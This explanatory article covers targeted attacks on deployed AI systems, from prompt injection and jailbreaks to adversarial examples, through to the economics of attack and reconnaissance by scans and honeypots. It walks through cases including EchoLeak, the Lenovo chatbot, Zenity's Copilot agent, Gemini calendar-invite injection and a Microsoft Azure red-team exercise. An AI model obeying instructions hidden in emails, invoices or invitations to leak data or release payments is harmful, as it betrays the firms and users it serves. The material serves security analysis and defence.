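# Targeted Campaigns Against Specific Deployed AI Systems

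## What a targeted campaign against an AI system is

A targeted campaign against an AI system is a sustained effort to make one organisation's system fail, leak information or act for the attacker. The attacker takes a series of linked steps, tailoring them with knowledge of how that system works. A generic attack needs no such knowledge, because the attacker writes it once and tries it on every system within reach. Similarly, some email fraudsters send an identical false invoice to a million addresses, while others spend weeks learning who approves payments at a single firm.

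Language models, the programs behind chatbots, make attractive targets because of what organisations now connect to them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards institute NIST, describes developers connecting models to tools and data including corporate databases, web browsing and command lines. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) argues that AI also changes what intruders want. Intruders used to break into networks to gain privileges and copy data. They can now target the AI's output instead, and slow it down, flood its operators with false alarms or make it wrong more often.

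### The parts of a deployment

A deployment is the whole running system an attacker faces, and the model is rarely all of it. Smith and Ingram treat the model as one component of a larger system, connected to data stores and other programs.

A hypothetical insurer has an AI claims assistant that reads incoming email, searches claim files, replies to senders and can approve payments of up to 500 euros without asking a person. A policyholder emails to say that a stone has cracked her windscreen, and attaches a garage's invoice for 320 euros.

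Her email first goes through a separate filter that blocks suspicious inputs (another filter checks the assistant's output before it is sent). Software then searches the claim files for her policy and earlier claims and pulls out the matching passages, a step known as retrieval. Next, the software assembles one long text. The text starts with the system prompt, the insurer's standing instructions on which claims the assistant may settle, what evidence it needs and when to pass a case to a human. The retrieved passages, the email and the invoice follow. The software sends this text to the base model, a general-purpose language model that the insurer rents from a supplier.

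The model can reply to the policyholder or request a tool, which is a function that the surrounding software runs on the model's behalf, such as another search or a payment. Tools work through accounts, which have permissions. The assistant's account can read every claim file and release money, but the payment software blocks any single payment above 500 euros, whatever the model writes.

The model itself only produces text, and other programs act on that text to handle files and payments. An attacker who controls the text can do whatever the assistant's account can do, but no more. This is also why it matters that the payment software enforces the ceiling. If the insurer had only written "never pay more than 500 euros" in the system prompt, an attacker could try to get the model to ignore it.

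### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and adversarial examples

Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security flaws in language-model applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. The insurer knows that the system prompt is an instruction and the invoice is evidence, but the model receives both as one sequence of text. Anyone who can write text in the invoice can therefore try to give the model instructions. SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command, exploits a similar flaw.

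Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it to the model, and indirect if the attacker hides it in content that the system reads. The insurer's assistant has no public chat window, so an outsider's text arrives inside an email or an attachment, and the injection is indirect. The distinction can be unclear when a fraudster emails the assistant and gets an answer, because the exchange is close to a conversation. It is clearer when a dishonest garage hides a sentence in an invoice and an honest policyholder forwards the file. Neither she nor the insurer knows that the sentence is there.

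A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something that its developer trained it, or its operator told it, to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues class it as a kind of direct prompting attack. Jailbreaks and injections overlap, but the insurer has good reason to distinguish them, because a base model with an excellent record against jailbreaks could still approve a thief's payout. The assistant is meant to approve claims such as 480 euros for a dented door, and no model developer trained the base model to refuse them. A thief may therefore need only an instruction that the model mistakes for the insurer's own.

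Adversarial examples come from older research on models that sort inputs into classes. An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but that the model misclassifies. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known case from 2013, in which a model labels a photograph of a school bus "ostrich" after faint noise is added. The 2013 work treated the search for the noise as an optimisation problem. Let *x* be the original image, *f* the model, δ the change and *t* the wrong label the attacker has picked. The attacker looks for the smallest δ, measured by its length ‖δ‖₂, for which *f*(*x* + δ) = *t*.

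Machine-learning researchers call such an example "targeted" because the attacker chooses the wrong answer. In an untargeted example any wrong answer will do, and the condition becomes *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*, where *y* is the correct label. "Targeted" describes the output in this usage but the victim in "targeted campaign", so an attack can be targeted in one sense and not the other. Suppose the insurer adds a classifier that sorts photographs of damaged cars. A rival who wants to discredit that classifier, and does not care which mistakes it makes, is running a targeted campaign with untargeted examples. Someone who sells a sticker that makes many firms' classifiers label a car a write-off has a targeted example, but the attack is generic because it isn't aimed at one particular system.

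Real attackers often fool AI systems without using mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box describe how much an attacker knows. White-box attacks assume full knowledge of the model, its training data and any defences. Black-box attacks assume little beyond the ability to send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. A stranger who can only email the insurer's assistant and read its replies is at the black-box end, while a former employee who remembers the system prompt is closer to the white-box end. Reconnaissance also moves an attacker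 towards the white-box end.

### Four levels of specificity

An attack can be tailored to a family of models, a product that many firms buy, one organisation's deployment, or one user. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American research organisation MITRE, includes examples of all four.

An attack can target a whole model family. Language models sometimes name software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under one of those names and wait for users to install it. Users of the same or similar models may be given the same invented name, whichever company they work for, so the attacker does not need to know who they are.

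EchoLeak, an attack that researchers at Aim Security discovered in 2025, was tailored to one product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, but not to any particular customer. A single email could make the office assistant search the recipient's data and send some of it to the attacker, even if the recipient never opened the message. The attack had to get past several of Copilot's protections, including its defences against prompt injection and its removal of links.

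The attack on Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, Lena, is an example of targeting at the level of one organisation. Researchers at the news site Cybernews got Lena to write web code into its own chat history, then asked for a human. When a support worker opened the transcript, the code ran in the worker's browser and could send out the cookie that kept them logged in. The attack depended on how the support desk handed conversations over. A system more like the insurer's assistant is an agent that the security firm Zenity built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, modelled on one at the consultancy McKinsey. It read a customer-service inbox, looked up past dealings and emailed the right consultant. Zenity's researchers used injections to learn which data sources and tools the agent had, then wrote a prompt that made it email customer records out. Because the agent was a replica on a real platform,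 the exercise is evidence about the method but not about McKinsey's defences. Microsoft has fixed the issue, though MITRE warns that other prompts may still work.

To target a single user, researchers at SafeBreach put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the recipient asked Google's Gemini about upcoming events, the title became part of the conversation, and even a later reply of "thanks" could trigger the instructions. Gemini then deleted appointments or operated the windows and boiler in the victim's home, depending on what the victim had connected to it.

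In that last case, the flaw was in the product, but the invitation and the list of things her account could control were specific to the user. The levels therefore describe what an attacker has to know, and one attack can draw on several. In another Zenity demonstration, an email to a Copilot user combined instructions tailored to how Copilot cites its sources with false bank details for a particular supplier that an employee was about to pay. ATLAS labels all six of these cases "exercise", meaning that researchers staged them. They show that each level of fit is possible, but they are little evidence of how often criminals tailor attacks in these ways, which depends partly on cost.

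The insurer's system divides along the same lines.

| Part | What other firms share | What is the insurer's own |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The model, with every customer of the supplier | The choice of model and version |
| System prompt | Perhaps some wording from a supplier's template | The rules for settling claims |
| Retrieval | The search software | The claim files |
| Tools | Standard email and payment programs | Their connection to the assistant, and the 500-euro ceiling |
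| Filters | A filter bought from a vendor | Its settings and any added rules |
| Accounts | The login system | The permissions and the people |

Vassilev and colleagues describe both halves of this arrangement. A few base models support a wide range of applications, so a weakness in one model can reach all the applications built on it, and each application adds weaknesses of its own. An attacker can rent the same base model, buy the same filter and practise on both in private, but he can learn about the right-hand column only from what the insurer publishes, the people who work with the insurer, or the assistant's own answers.

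### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a joint project of MITRE, Microsoft and other organisations. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) presented it as a framework for security analysts, initially filled with attacks that Microsoft and MITRE had vetted as effective against production systems. It was modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS and ATT&CK as complementary and bases ATLAS on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams.

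The catalogue has three layers. Tactics are the attacker's aims at a given moment, such as reconnaissance or initial access. Techniques are ways of achieving them. Case studies list techniques in the order somebody used them, and by July 2026 their numbering had reached 68. Fourteen of the 16 tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK, and the other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers every way of reaching the model, from full knowledge of its internals to using a product that contains it. In AI Attack Staging, the attacker uses knowledge of the target and access to it to tailor the attack. A generic attack leaves out staging. MITRE notes that some staging can happen offline, where the defender has little chance to interfere.

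MITRE labels each ATLAS case study as an incident or an exercise, and grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, where "realized" means that real attackers have used it. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one phase of work with industry, much of it on AI agents, and a change to monthly releases. The division between ATLAS and its parent catalogue, ATT&CK, is also becoming less clear, since the October 2026 version of ATT&CK adds AI-focused techniques of its own, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

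### The Azure exercise

One of the oldest entries in ATLAS describes a campaign from beginning to end. In 2020 Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. MITRE breaks the operation into eight steps.

The team first gathered information about the machine-learning model behind the service. It entered the network with a valid account, found the model file and the training data, and copied both out by conventional means. It then used them to craft adversarial examples offline, where it could discard failures without sending them to the live service. Next, it submitted the examples to the running model through an exposed programming interface to check that they worked in production. It then replayed them in the actual attack, which achieved its goal.

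The check against the live interface was useful even though the team already had the model file, because an input that fools the model alone can still fail against the full deployed system.

MITRE gives each step about a sentence and no measurements, so its entry shows the order of the work but not how often it succeeds. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*, a report on a conference talk by Hyrum Anderson of Microsoft, gives a fuller account of what is very probably the same exercise. The target was a system that assigned customers' cloud workloads to physical machines. Anderson's team started with working credentials, assuming a real attacker could get some by phishing, and found that anyone with a login could read the training data. The team used that data to build what Anderson called a "poor man's" replica of the model, partly because it did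 not know what logging and monitoring surrounded the real one. It worked out offline which resource requests would lead the system to overcommit a machine. It then logged in through a different account, made those requests and ran workloads that consumed as much as possible, which starved everyone else's programs on the same hardware of resources.

The two accounts disagree on one point, which is whether the team copied the model file, as MITRE reports, or built an imitation, as Anderson reports. Neither MITRE nor Anderson says that both accounts describe the same exercise, so that remains an inference.

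On either version, much of the work was ordinary intrusion. Logging in with a valid account and copying files would be the same in a raid on any company database. This fits Smith and Ingram's view that, for somebody who already has access to the network, conventional attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones. The Azure team used both kinds of attack, and stealing the files made the mathematical one easier. Microsoft similarly concluded from its wider experience that attackers steal a model more as a step towards evading it than for its own sake.

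The insurer has no such file to steal, because the base model stays with the supplier. But an intruder on its network could find the system prompt, the tool definitions and the claim files. With those and a rented copy of the same base model, the intruder could build a fairly close replica of the assistant and rehearse the attack on it, much as Anderson's team did with its own replica.

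## When it pays to attack one organisation's system

A thief who builds a replica of an insurer's AI assistant to rehearse on spends money before submitting the first false claim. The same money could pay for a cruder attack on thousands of firms at once. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) works out when the expensive, targeted attack makes sense. Herley, a Microsoft researcher, was writing about criminals who rob individual internet users, but the same calculation applies to attacks on organisations.

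### Herley's model

Herley classifies attacks by how their cost grows with the number of users attacked. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N users, an attack is scalable when C(2N) < 2C(N), meaning that reaching twice as many users costs less than twice as much. Usually it costs far less. For example, a spammer equipped to send five million emails can send ten million for almost the same price. An attack is non-scalable, or targeted, when C(2N) = 2C(N), which happens when each victim takes separate work.

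In both cases the reward is R(N) = N × Y × V, where N is the number of users attacked, Y is the yield (the share of those users who fall victim), and V is the average amount the attacker takes from each victim. Profit is R − C, where C is the cost of the attack.

Suppose a mass attacker (s) and a targeted attacker (n) have the same budget. The targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and matches the mass attacker's takings only if

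Yₙ / Yₛ ≥ (Nₛ / Nₙ) × (Vₛ / Vₙ).

If a mass attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people, and a targeted attacker takes 1,000 times as much from each victim, the targeted attacker needs ten times the success rate to take as much in total.

The gap in reach can be much wider than that. Herley takes a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800, and assumes it just broke even. For the same money, an attacker who spends an hour on each victim at the minimum wage reaches 386 people, or one for every 900,000 emails. A better success rate cannot make up the difference. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, which is only 4.5 times as many.

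The targeted attacker therefore needs richer victims. They exist only if a few people hold most of the value, and the attacker can find them only if that value is visible from outside. Wealth fits the first condition well, since fewer than 2% of Americans are richer than the average. Attacking anyone else isn't worth the attacker's time, which is Herley's explanation for why so many people neglect their security and come to no harm.

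AI deployments probably vary just as much in their value to a thief. A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours offers almost nothing to steal, while the insurer's assistant can release money and read every claim file. If the insurer advertises payouts within minutes, a thief can guess that it pays small claims without human approval.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A generic attack costs 20,000 euros to prepare and reaches 10,000 systems. It works on 1% of them, or 100 systems, and gains 300 euros from each. The attacker takes in 30,000 euros, for a profit of 10,000 euros.

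An attack tailored to the insurer costs 15,000 euros and works with probability 0.4. To break even on average, the attacker needs a prize of 37,500 euros (15,000 / 0.4). Because each payout is capped at 500 euros, the attacker would have to collect at least 75 fraudulent payouts before anyone notices.

To be worthwhile, the attack on the insurer has to do better than break even, because the attacker could instead spend the money on the generic attack, which returns 1.50 euros for every euro spent. Matching that rate would take an expected return of 22,500 euros, which requires a prize of 56,250 euros.

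If AI agents did most of the work and cut the cost to 1,500 euros, the break-even prize would fall to 3,750 euros, which eight payouts would cover. Many more firms have 3,750 euros within reach of an AI assistant than have 37,500. If value is as concentrated as Herley supposes, a tenfold fall in cost could therefore make far more than ten times as many targets worthwhile.

The insurer can make the attack less profitable. Defences that cut the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.04 would raise the break-even prize back to 37,500 euros. The insurer could also limit automatic payments to a total of 3,000 euros a day. If someone spots the fraud on the first day, this limit would keep the prize below the 3,750 euros that the attacker needs to break even when the chance of success is still 0.4.

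### Finding the victim and getting paid

The 15,000 euros has to cover more than the attack itself. In a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley lists three jobs that a criminal must pay for: choosing a victim, getting in, and turning access into money.

Choosing targets is hard because the attacker cannot see in advance which firms will be profitable. Suppose that one firm in 10,000 is worth attacking and that the attacker can afford nineteen failures for each success. One attack in 20 must then succeed, which is 500 times the share of worthwhile firms, so the attacker needs an outward sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile firms as among firms in general. Having a chatbot falls far short of that. Any given sign also becomes less reliable as good targets become rarer. If 90% of the firms a sign picks out are good targets when such targets make up 1% of the population,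 only about 0.9% will be when they make up one in 100,000.

Collecting the stolen money is also expensive. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules" to receive the money and forward it by an irreversible method. Herley notes that thieves can use each mule only once or twice. Someone who tricks the insurer's assistant into 75 payouts would need a supply of accounts to receive them, and might find getting those accounts harder than the prompt injection.

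### Attacks that are both broad and deep

*Where Do All the Attacks Go? (2011)* gives an example of information that costs too much to gather. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally let an attacker into their bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth. This calculation depends on a person doing the research.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued in May 2025 that language models would change it. They start from a simple formula:

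value = (profit per exploit) × (number affected) − (cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit).

An exploit, a working method of using a flaw, costs a lot up front, so criminals spread that cost over as many victims as they can. They prefer popular software because an exploit for a program with 10 million users may cost more than one for a program with 10,000, but not 1,000 times more. They also treat every victim alike. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works on almost anyone, so criminals use it even on a machine that holds a secret its owner would pay more to protect. Attackers can seldom both reach many victims and tailor the attack to each one, because tailoring takes hours of skilled human work.

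A language model can do some of those hours of work. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to make small targets worth attacking by lowering the cost of finding flaws in obscure software. They also expect the models to raise the profit per victim by identifying what each one has that is worth taking.

They tested the second idea on the Enron emails, half a million messages sent and received by 150 employees of the failed energy company. A conventional tool for finding sensitive data found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were real. A language model found over 600 and was right more than 95% of the time. It also found information that no fixed-pattern search would catch, such as an executive's affair with another employee.

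The conventional tool cost $1.50 for the whole collection, and the cheapest suitable language models cost roughly $60 to $100. The researchers calculated that the language model was better value if a stolen password was worth more than $0.40, or a credit card number more than $4.48. They assumed that a person could weed out false alarms for free, which favours the older tool. The language models cost between 40 and 67 cents for each of the 150 employees. That is little for reading all of a person's correspondence, but far more than spam costs per recipient.

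The test covers only the last of Herley's three jobs. The attacker already has access to the target, which is a person's mailbox rather than an AI system. But an intruder who extracts claim files through the insurer's assistant also has to find the few valuable pages among thousands, and can now do that for the price of a dinner.

Carlini and colleagues also argue that a language model's mistakes hardly matter to a criminal, because if 10% of attempts fail on imaginary flaws, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. This is true for an attacker with a million victims, but it fits campaigns against a single organisation less well, because the attacker may lose everything if the first clumsy attempt alerts the insurer.

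### What AI agents cost in late 2026

Carlini and colleagues' assessment of language models was fair for early 2025 but is now out of date. They wrote that the models were not yet as capable as human experts at finding or exploiting flaws, and so would be little help to well-resourced groups pursuing one rich victim.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how well OpenAI's model found previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier, "Elite".

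The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security and no planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the median cost of a successful run in these tests was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The $2,800 that Herley's spammers earned from 350 million emails would pay for sixteen break-ins at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

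A real attacker would pay more than that. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions of these models from helping with attacks. The simulated network had no security staff watching it, no cloud systems and no real users, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial internal access than AISI had intended. A real attacker would also have to choose the target and make money from the attack afterwards.

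Costs are nevertheless moving in the same direction in real attacks. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Its officials attributed the rise to speed and persistence at low cost. The attackers combine software written for security testing with either cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or access bought from illegal resellers. NCSC officials said the agents search exhaustively and learn immediately from their failures (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

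Attacking a chosen target can take little human work. In one case Johnson reports, an attacker picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, without suggesting where to look or how. After 90 minutes the agent had found and used an SQL injection flaw. Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike, who described the case, stressed how rudimentary the instructions were. Other analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malware for each victim, which would make little sense if tailoring still took a lot of work.

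In Herley's terms these attacks are still non-scalable, because twenty break-ins at $168 each cost twenty times as much as one, and no criminal will spend $168 on each of a million strangers. But the cost per victim has fallen. If a targeted attacker can reach ten times as many victims for the same money, the ratio Nₛ / Nₙ in Herley's inequality falls by a factor of ten, and so does the advantage in value that the attacker needs.

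The NCSC's evidence concerns ordinary computer networks, and its officials say none of the weaknesses were new. The evidence does not include the cost of a prompt injection tailored to one firm's assistant. But much of the work in a campaign against an AI system can be ordinary intrusion, as it was in Microsoft's Azure exercise, and ordinary intrusion has become cheaper.

The price of an attack will probably keep falling. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI estimated open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten, and that open models' safeguards are easy to bypass. The NCSC expects open models to roughly match the Zero Energy results during 2027, according to KBY Technologies.

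Cheap attempts do not automatically favour the attacker. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers a target with n separate defences, each of which fails against a given attack with probability p. The chance that at least one of N independent attacks gets through them all is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

If a system has ten weak defences that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attacks succeeds is about one in 1,000. To keep the same odds against a million attacks, the defender needs about 25 such defences, which is two and a half times as many defences for 200,000 times as many attacks.

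This is encouraging only to the extent that the defences are independent. The insurer has far fewer than 25 layers between an incoming email and a payment, and some of them may fail together, for instance if its filter is a language model that misreads the same sentence as the base model does.

### Reusing an attack on the next firm

Herley's two categories are less distinct when many firms build on the same components. Suppose that 9,000 of the 15,000 euros in the example went on learning how to get past the base model and a filter that the insurer bought from a vendor, and 6,000 on the insurer's own rules and accounts. Attacking a second insurer with the same base model and filter would then cost only 6,000 euros, and the break-even prize would be 15,000 euros instead of 37,500. Attacking ten such insurers would cost 69,000 euros, less than half the cost of ten separate campaigns. By Herley's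 definition, the attack has become partly scalable, although each firm still requires some separate work.

The split between 9,000 and 6,000 euros is a guess, like the other figures in the example, but firms do share base models and the weaknesses in them. A small insurer that looks too poor to justify a full campaign may therefore be worth another 6,000 euros to an attacker who has already run one against a different firm.

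Reuse also has drawbacks for the attacker. Lohn observes that when attackers repeat an identical technique against one target, the attempts typically all succeed or all fail. Similarly, when firms share a component, a fix from its supplier should make that part of the attacker's work useless against all of them at once. Each additional victim also makes it more likely that someone will report the attack to the supplier.

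### Attackers who are not after money

Break-even calculations apply to attackers who steal for money. Carlini and colleagues deliberately leave out people who attack from curiosity or ideology, to steal trade secrets, or for national security. Their example of an ideological attack is from 1996, when hackers changed the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice". Such attackers can often skip the last of Herley's three jobs because, as Herley notes, they have usually finished once they are in. They may also be able to skip the first. A spy who wants one politician's medical claims, or a rival who wants to embarrass this particular insurer, already has a target and does not need to search for a profitable one. Security researchers are another exception. For example, the Zenity staff who attacked a replica of a McKinsey agent did not need a buyer for the customer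 records.

Cost still matters to all of them, because even an intelligence service has limited money and skilled staff. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. An activist group that could never have raised 15,000 euros for a campaign might well be able to run one that costs 1,500.

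The insurer therefore has to do more than make theft unprofitable. A limit of 3,000 euros a day on automatic payments may persuade a thief to go elsewhere, but it doesn't protect the claim files, which the assistant can read without making a payment.

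## Reconnaissance from public sources and internet scans

An attacker who has chosen the insurer as a target can learn a lot about its claims assistant without sending it a message. MITRE calls this stage reconnaissance, which means gathering information about an AI system to plan later steps. Most of the reconnaissance techniques in ATLAS consist of reading what the victim, its staff and its suppliers have published.

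### What the insurer and its suppliers publish

Suppose the insurer's data scientists write a research paper about the classifier that sorts photographs of damaged cars. Such papers often describe a model and its training in enough detail for others to reproduce the work. MITRE notes that organisations often train open-source architectures on their own data, so an attacker who knows the architecture can build a closer imitation of the model to practise attacks on.

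Engineering blogs tend to be more practical. A post about making the assistant faster might mention that it searches the policyholder's own file and the five most similar past claims. The insurer has then disclosed the design of its retrieval step, and a thief knows which documents end up in front of the model. MITRE's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets* treats this as a technique in its own right, because an attacker who has identified the sources can concentrate on tampering with them. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for a system with a retrieval step.)

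Job advertisements mostly disclose suppliers. In ATT&CK, MITRE (2020) lists hiring and contracts among the business information that attackers look for. If the insurer advertises for an engineer who has worked with a named base model and a named vendor's filter, any reader can tell which model and filter to practise on. A supplier's case study can do more damage because the supplier writes it to win customers. If the insurer's head of claims says in a case study that 70% of windscreen claims never reach a person, attackers learn roughly where humans step in.

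Interface documentation shows where outside text enters the system. Garages that bill the insurer electronically need to know which file formats it accepts and which fields to fill in. If one field is for remarks, and the remarks reach the assistant, a dishonest garage knows where to write instructions for it. The insurer's website may also reveal business rules. For example, a promise to pay glass claims "up to 500 euros within minutes" reveals the payment software's limit.

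Companies can disclose far more through app stores and public code sites, usually by accident. If the damage classifier runs on the customer's phone, the model file is inside the app, and anyone who downloads the app can craft adversarial examples against the real model. If an engineer leaves the assistant's configuration files in a public code repository, an attacker gets the system prompt, the list of tools and perhaps some passwords. MITRE added a separate technique for agent configuration files to ATLAS in April 2026.

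Knowing the names of a system's components helps an attacker because other people have already attacked those components. Someone who knows which base model and filter the insurer uses can look up published research on their weaknesses, which sometimes includes working code. ATLAS also lists this search as a technique.

It is unclear how much real attackers use such material. MITRE grades active scanning, in which the attacker probes the victim's systems, as "realized", but searching a victim's website as only "demonstrated" and reading its technical blog as only "feasible". The grades may differ partly because victims can log scans of their own servers but have no record of an attacker reading their job advertisements on a recruitment site.

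### Certificate logs and internet-wide scans

Outsiders can also see information that the insurer never decided to publish. When a company obtains a certificate, the file that lets browsers encrypt their connection to its website, the issuer normally enters the site's name in a public log. The security firm Intruder searched these logs for names that began with "ai" or "llm" or were associated with popular AI software, and collected just over two million hosts. Anyone who found a test server called "llm-test" under the insurer's domain would learn that the insurer is experimenting with a language model and where to find it.

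Companies such as Censys and Shodan try addresses across the internet and index the servers that respond. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*, reports that Censys found AI-related software open to the internet on 164,088 servers in October 2025 and on 267,915 by July 2026, a rise of 63%. Most were running the programs behind chatbots rather than chatbots themselves. The largest group, 113,926 servers, ran n8n, an automation tool that stores the credentials for the systems it connects. Censys could read the version number on 89% of these, and 76% of the servers with a readable version ran a release with at least one critical flaw. Censys cautions that exposure does not prove a system is vulnerable.

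Counts of exposed servers for a single product can differ widely. Ollama is a program for running open models on one's own hardware. By default, only the machine it runs on can reach it, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it does not require a password. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports that the security firm Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys, found 175,108. Rapid7 scanned on one day, while SentinelLABS counted every server it saw over 293 days, 36% of which it saw only once.

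*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), an academic study, found 152,137 servers in scans over 362 days, close to the SentinelLABS total. Insecure Stack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* found over 25,000 in Shodan's index in April 2026, compared with 1,139 the previous September, though some of that rise is probably due to Shodan's improved detection of these servers.

An attacker's list of exposed servers goes out of date quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) scanned for servers that offer tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Of the 464 servers it confirmed in one run, 193 were gone three days later.

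A scan also finds machines more easily than it identifies their owners. SentinelLABS traced 56% of its Ollama servers to fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers, and could not classify the network type of another 19%. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey of 320,102 public AI services, found that more than 210,000 had no valid domain name. Certificate logs are therefore more useful than scans to someone who has already picked a victim, because they can be searched by domain name.

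The insurer's assistant would not appear in any of these counts, because its base model runs on the supplier's machines and the assistant has no public address. But a forgotten test server or an n8n server holding the password to the claims inbox could appear.

### Two honeypot studies

Honeypots, decoy systems put online to see who attacks them, reveal more about who is doing the scanning. The security firm GreyNoise ran decoys that imitated Ollama servers, logged 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, and found two separate campaigns among them.

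The larger campaign began on 28 December. In eleven days, two internet addresses opened 80,469 sessions, 88% of the total, and probed more than 73 model endpoints, trying names from every major model family. GreyNoise thinks whoever ran them was looking for misconfigured proxies, servers that pass requests on to a commercial model at the owner's expense. The messages were harmless. The two addresses sent "hi" 32,716 times and asked 27,778 times how many states the United States has, probably because the answer helps to identify the model. Both addresses had a record of exploiting known flaws in other software, so GreyNoise concluded that a professional attacker was compiling a target list.

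In the smaller campaign, visitors tried to make the decoys contact outside servers, which would show that a stranger could control where the decoys connect. The traffic came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of the attacks carried the same technical signature, so the visitors probably used the same tool. GreyNoise believes the visitors were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, because researchers routinely use this kind of test. But it suspected they were stretching the rules, because of the campaign's scale and a burst of 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas.

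Zenity Labs, part of the firm that staged the McKinsey-style exercise, used a wider range of decoys between 22 February and 3 June 2026. The decoys imitated Ollama, the model proxy LiteLLM, the agent assistant OpenClaw, and LangServe, a tool for putting language-model applications online. Zenity sorted the visits by what the visitor wanted to know.

| What the visitor did | Requests | Source addresses | Requests per address |
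|---|---|---|---|
| Checked whether the server was alive, or read its software version | About 60,000 | 235 | About 255 |
| Read the list of available models | About 31,000 | About 1,000 | About 31 |
| Asked the model to identify itself | 446 | 57 | About 8 |

The totals are a poor measure of how many people were interested, because just two addresses sent about 44,000 greetings. One sent "Hi" to each of eight models 2,619 times. The other sent "hello" about 23,000 times across 31 models while trying 40 different access keys.

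Zenity suspects a broad malicious campaign. It accepts that harmless researchers use the same methods, but cites the volume of requests and the fact that threat databases had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. The volume is weak evidence because sending a greeting takes little effort. The flags are better evidence, but past misuse of an address doesn't establish what its user wanted from an AI server.

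### What the scanners are looking for

Didier Stevens, an incident handler at the security training organisation SANS, saw the question about the states in his own logs. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) writes that people send it to find open models: "Not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them." Running a large model is expensive, so free access to someone else's has a market value. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise told IT Brew that brokers who sell access would value a list of open models.

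Other evidence fits Stevens's reading. Elzer and colleagues ran four Ollama decoys for 84 days and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. About 79% only read information about the models or the software. Most prompts were trivial, such as simple sums. Some visitors tried to install cryptocurrency miners, and there were 501 attempts to download models with their safety training removed. A newer study, *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026), counted 426,832 requests to 14 decoys from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. Only about 6% of the addresses ever asked a model to generate anything.

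That 6% is weak evidence against Stevens's view that people want free computing, because the decoy had no working model for them to use. Rapid7 examined real servers and, according to Cornelißen, found traces of outsiders on 4,209 of the 7,675, or 54.8%. Outsiders had left labels on 3,091 of them. Some labels contained the server's own address, which suggests that somebody is cataloguing the servers. On 1,817 servers, the model list included models loaded from a bare numerical address.

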